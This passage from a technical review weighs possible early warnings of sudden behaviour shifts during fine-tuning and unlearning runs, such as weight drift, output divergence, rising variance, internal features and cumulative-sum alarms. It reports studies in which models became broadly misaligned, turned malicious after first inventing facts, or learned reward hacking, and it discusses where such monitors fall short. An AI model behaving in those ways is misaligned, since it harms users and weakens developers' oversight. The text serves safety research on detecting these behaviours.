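Their results are also limited to one model and mainly one dataset, and the comparison at step 200 appears to set the rank-1 adapter's turn against misalignment scores from the rank-32 run. A mismatch at step 200 would also be expected if behaviour lags behind the internal change, as Arnold and Lörch found. The irregular turns in the later phases are harder to dismiss. A developer therefore can't assume that a gradient peak or a sharp turn will signal a jump, even in the kind of training where researchers first reported these signs.

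### Distance from the starting model

Measuring how far the weights have moved takes little compute, but the measure may respond too late. Some evidence comes from grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. In one experiment in *ILDR* (2026), a measure of how well the network's internal states separated the classes moved at step 3,800, the network learned the rule at step 5,100, and the size of the weights gave a signal only at step 5,500. In Howe's grokking experiments, the size of the weights forecast the jump in ordinary runs, but its median lead time dropped to zero when an intervention held that size fixed.

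The removal experiments give little evidence that distance can warn of a jump. Xu and colleagues compared the internal states of models before and after a single removal request, and the similarity stayed close to its maximum of 1.0 in every layer even though accuracy on the forget set had fallen.

*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) follows models through a series of removal requests and measures how far each request moves the weights. The weights moved less as the series went on, and the drop was largest at the requests where forgetting failed most badly. A developer could use this to detect that removal has stopped working, but not to predict it, because the drop and the failure happened at the same time.

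The distance a model's weights move in a particular direction may be more informative than the total distance they move. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) fine-tunes chat models on ordinary instructions, which gradually makes them less safe. In Qwen3-8B, the safety score declined slowly at first and then collapsed, while the weights drifted along a "danger direction" associated with unsafe behaviour. Between 3,000 and 50,000 training examples, the drift increased from about 8 to about 12 and the safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

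This is close to a removal run, because the model is losing its refusals. But the developer needs to know the direction in advance, and a correlation between drift and safety doesn't show that drift changes first. In Qwen3-8B, the slow early decline of the safety score may be as good a warning as drift. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't show the same pattern on one of the two datasets, where it declined more evenly.

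Combining several measurements that take little compute can help predict a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. The predictor uses the model's drift, the diversity of its output and the uncertainty of the reward model. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.82, which means that it ranks a case that leads to reward hacking above one that doesn't 82 per cent of the time. It can still produce many false alarms. Suppose one interval in ten leads to reward hacking, and a threshold catches 78 per cent of those intervals and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others. More than three quarters of the alarms are then false.

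### Changes in the whole output distribution

A developer can also compare the model's predictions at nearby checkpoints without deciding in advance which behaviour matters. One such measure is

D(t) = average of KL( π_{t−s}(· | x) ‖ π_t(· | x) ) over a fixed set of texts x

where π_t gives the next-token probabilities at step t. This requires only one pass per text, and a peak in D marks a time when the predictions are changing quickly.

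Measures of this kind can reveal a transition that the loss curve doesn't show. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the divergence of the text it produced and its dispersion, which measures how much word counts vary. Both changed abruptly when the model went from writing fragments to writing words, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. But they changed at the same time as the text, so they detected the transition without forecasting it.

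The dangerous part of a change may be small. If alignment accounts for 3 per cent of the total change, an alarm on that total responds mainly to style and length. It could give an early warning when style happens to change first, but it would also go off in harmless runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score averaged over all the tests would have missed the change.

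In a removal run, D is worth calculating separately for the forget set, closely related material and unrelated text. The run is meant to raise D on the forget set, but a rise on related material could be an early sign of collateral damage.

### Rising variance before a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for general signs that a system is about to tip into another state. *Learning from the past* (2024) traces the common approach to Scheffer and colleagues, who in 2009 proposed monitoring variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each reading and the one before it). Both should rise before many kinds of tipping point because the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down.

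A simple model shows why. Let x(t) be the distance from equilibrium and suppose that

x(t + 1) = a · x(t) + noise

where a is between 0 and 1. The lag-1 autocorrelation is a, and the variance is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − a². As the system approaches the tipping point, a approaches 1. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large.

Estimating autocorrelation takes many readings. With 25 readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.17. A developer who evaluates every five steps of a 125-step removal run gets 25 readings in total, and the rise in variance has to occur within those readings.

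Evidence from neural networks is mixed. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that test accuracy under dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, becomes more variable before the network learns the general rule (grokking). *ILDR* also finds that its measure varies more, relative to its average, before grokking than after. But if variability is high throughout the earlier phase, it wouldn't show when the jump will come.

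In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a critical period in reinforcement learning for reasoning. A short round of fine-tuning helped when competing reasoning paths were in greatest conflict, but caused severe forgetting when done later. This is evidence that timing matters, but not that variance peaks before a jump. A small exploratory test on 26 long conversations with a Llama model found no rise in variance before the model broke its instructions. That test measured changes within a conversation rather than during training, and took only six readings per conversation.

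*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) shows that variance and autocorrelation can fall before a switch, instead of rising, if the region around the equilibrium becomes narrower and steeper.

Gradient ascent may not fit either account, because both assume a system near an equilibrium. In the two-class example, the model moves in the same direction from the first step and speeds up, so it never settles at an equilibrium.

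A rise in variance can also come from the metric. If the model shows a behaviour with probability p on each prompt, the variance of a single yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which rises from about 0.05 to 0.25 as p falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The readings therefore become noisier once p starts to fall, even if the training has no tipping point.

### Signals inside the model

Howe's previous-token head shows how much warning an internal signal can give when researchers know which component the ability depends on. Halving the learning rate made the time between the warning and the jump, measured in steps, 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs with various settings, the warning typically came 84 per cent of the way to the jump. Nobody has shown that forgetting gives such a warning, but if a removal run that collapses at step 412 gave one at the same proportion, it would come at about step 347, more than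 one interval of 50 steps ahead.

The closest candidate for an early warning of broad misbehaviour is the "toxic persona" feature, which OpenAI's researchers found to be more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. In their mixtures of good and bad data, its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, although misalignment scores were still zero. The feature therefore rose at a lower share of bad data than the misalignment score did, but each mixture was a separate completed run, so this doesn't show that it rises earlier within a run. It would have been a false alarm for the misalignment score in the 5 per cent runs, since these ended with a score of zero. It might still have detected something real, because it was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and scored zero on the same test.

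A related approach compares weight updates with a known misalignment direction. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Fierro and Roger that detected emergent misalignment this way without testing behaviour, though only in models with up to 7 billion weights.

Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished model, identify the mechanism behind an ability, and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. A developer in the middle of a run doesn't know which of many internal changes will matter.

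*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* gives a condition for divergence that doesn't depend on knowing how a run turns out. A developer could use it to identify which removal runs need close monitoring, but not to predict the step at which a collapse will come.

### A milder behaviour that appears first

Sometimes one bad behaviour appears before a worse one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical answers with different amounts of bad data and tested it every two training steps. In the medical runs, its tendency to invent facts began rising at step 2, while malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data.

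The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* gives the lead as 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. The onset times are only 12 to 14 steps apart, so the larger figure may come from comparing other points on the curves. Either lead would be useful if the model is evaluated every two steps, but both could fall between two evaluations 50 steps apart.

In the mathematical runs, the hallucination score rose above 60 while malice stayed close to zero, so an alarm based on the hallucination score would have been a false alarm. Park and colleagues suggest early stopping as a response but did not test it.

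Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar order with insecure code. In the seven runs that became broadly misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. But only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned with both seeds, so learning the task is a poor warning by itself. It is also little help in predicting when misalignment will appear, because the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

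These behaviours were all being learned. In a removal run, the nearest equivalent would be the forget examples that change first. If different examples switch at different steps, a developer could track the ones the model is least certain about and run a full evaluation when they begin to change. This would give no warning if all the examples switched together. The dip in retained ability that Scholten and colleagues observed came in the same epoch as the collapse, so it couldn't have given advance warning either.

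### A cumulative-sum alarm

Even a good sign is noisy, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when it has really moved. A cumulative sum combines several modest deviations that would not stand out individually. It dates back to work by Page in 1954. First convert each reading x into a standardised deviation, z = (x − μ)/σ, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ from an early stretch of the run. Then start with S = 0 and update it at every reading:

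S = max(0, S + z − k)

Here k is an allowance for ordinary variation, not the evaluation interval. The alarm goes off when S rises above a threshold h. In the following made-up series, k is 0.5 and the readings shift upwards at step 7.

| Step | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
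| 9 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

Setting h = 1 gives a false alarm at step 3. With h = 2, the alarm goes off at step 8, the second reading after the shift, and with h = 4, at step 10. A higher threshold prevents false alarms but delays the real one. For independent, normally distributed readings, a standard approximation gives the averages below.

| Threshold h | Steps until a false alarm | Readings needed, shift of 1 standard deviation | Readings needed, shift of 2 standard deviations |
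|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 4 |

In a run of 125 steps without any shift, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 96 per cent with h = 2, 31 per cent with h = 4 and 12 per cent with h = 5.

However, readings from training are not independent. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar sum to detect when a model's reasoning goes off course, but its threshold has no theoretical guarantee about false alarms because the readings overlap. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically, their sums vary about 1.7 times as much as sums of independent readings, so false alarms become more frequent. The developer should therefore set h from practice runs.

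In a removal run, the loss on the forget set is supposed to rise from the start, so a sum based on its level would eventually trigger the alarm in every successful run. Using the change in loss from one step to the next avoids this as long as the rise is steady. If μ and σ are very small, even a trivial change can produce a large z, so it also helps to require a minimum absolute change. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) adds such a minimum to its alarm to prevent false positives early in training.

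*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses cumulative sums on saved checkpoints to find when grammatical ability changed. That analysis can use the whole curve, but an alarm during removal can use only the readings taken so far.

### Using an alarm in a removal run

The developer can calculate the loss on a small, fixed part of the forget set at every step, along with the gradient and the distance the adapter has moved. The developer also keeps the adapters from the last 50 steps.

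When the alarm goes off, the developer pauses the run and does a full evaluation. If the target metric hasn't moved, the developer resets S to zero and continues. If the metric has started to fall, the developer lowers the learning rate and evaluates every few steps. The smaller steps also shrink the changes in the low-compute signals, so the old values of μ and σ no longer apply and the developer has to rely on full evaluations. If the metric is already past its target, the developer can go back to an earlier saved adapter.

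Consider the fall from 90 to 10 per cent between steps 412 and 422, with a target of 30 per cent. Suppose the signal that takes little compute to measure shifts by two standard deviations at step 408. With h = 4, the alarm typically comes at about step 410, before the metric starts to fall. If the signal shifts by only one standard deviation, the alarm comes at about step 415, when the metric has already fallen to 66 per cent. The developer can still stop in time, but by the scheduled evaluation at step 450 the metric would be at 10 per cent. A signal that moves only together with the target metric can therefore still be valuable if the developer reads it at every step.

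The scheduled evaluations should continue, because the model may change without setting off the alarm. Before relying on the alarm, the developer has to test it by choosing the thresholds on some practice runs, fixing them, and then measuring lead times and false alarms on other runs, including some with a learning rate too low to cause a collapse. The developer needs to repeat the test after changing the method or data, since Howe found that thresholds fitted to one kind of grokking task did not carry over to another.

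Barez and colleagues describe a similar loop of monitoring a signal, acting when it leaves its agreed range, and re-evaluating. They report that no published system runs the whole loop at scale. The removal experiments here supply only parts of it. They measure changes after a request, changes that coincide with success or failure, or conditions for divergence, and none gives both a lead time and a false-alarm rate.
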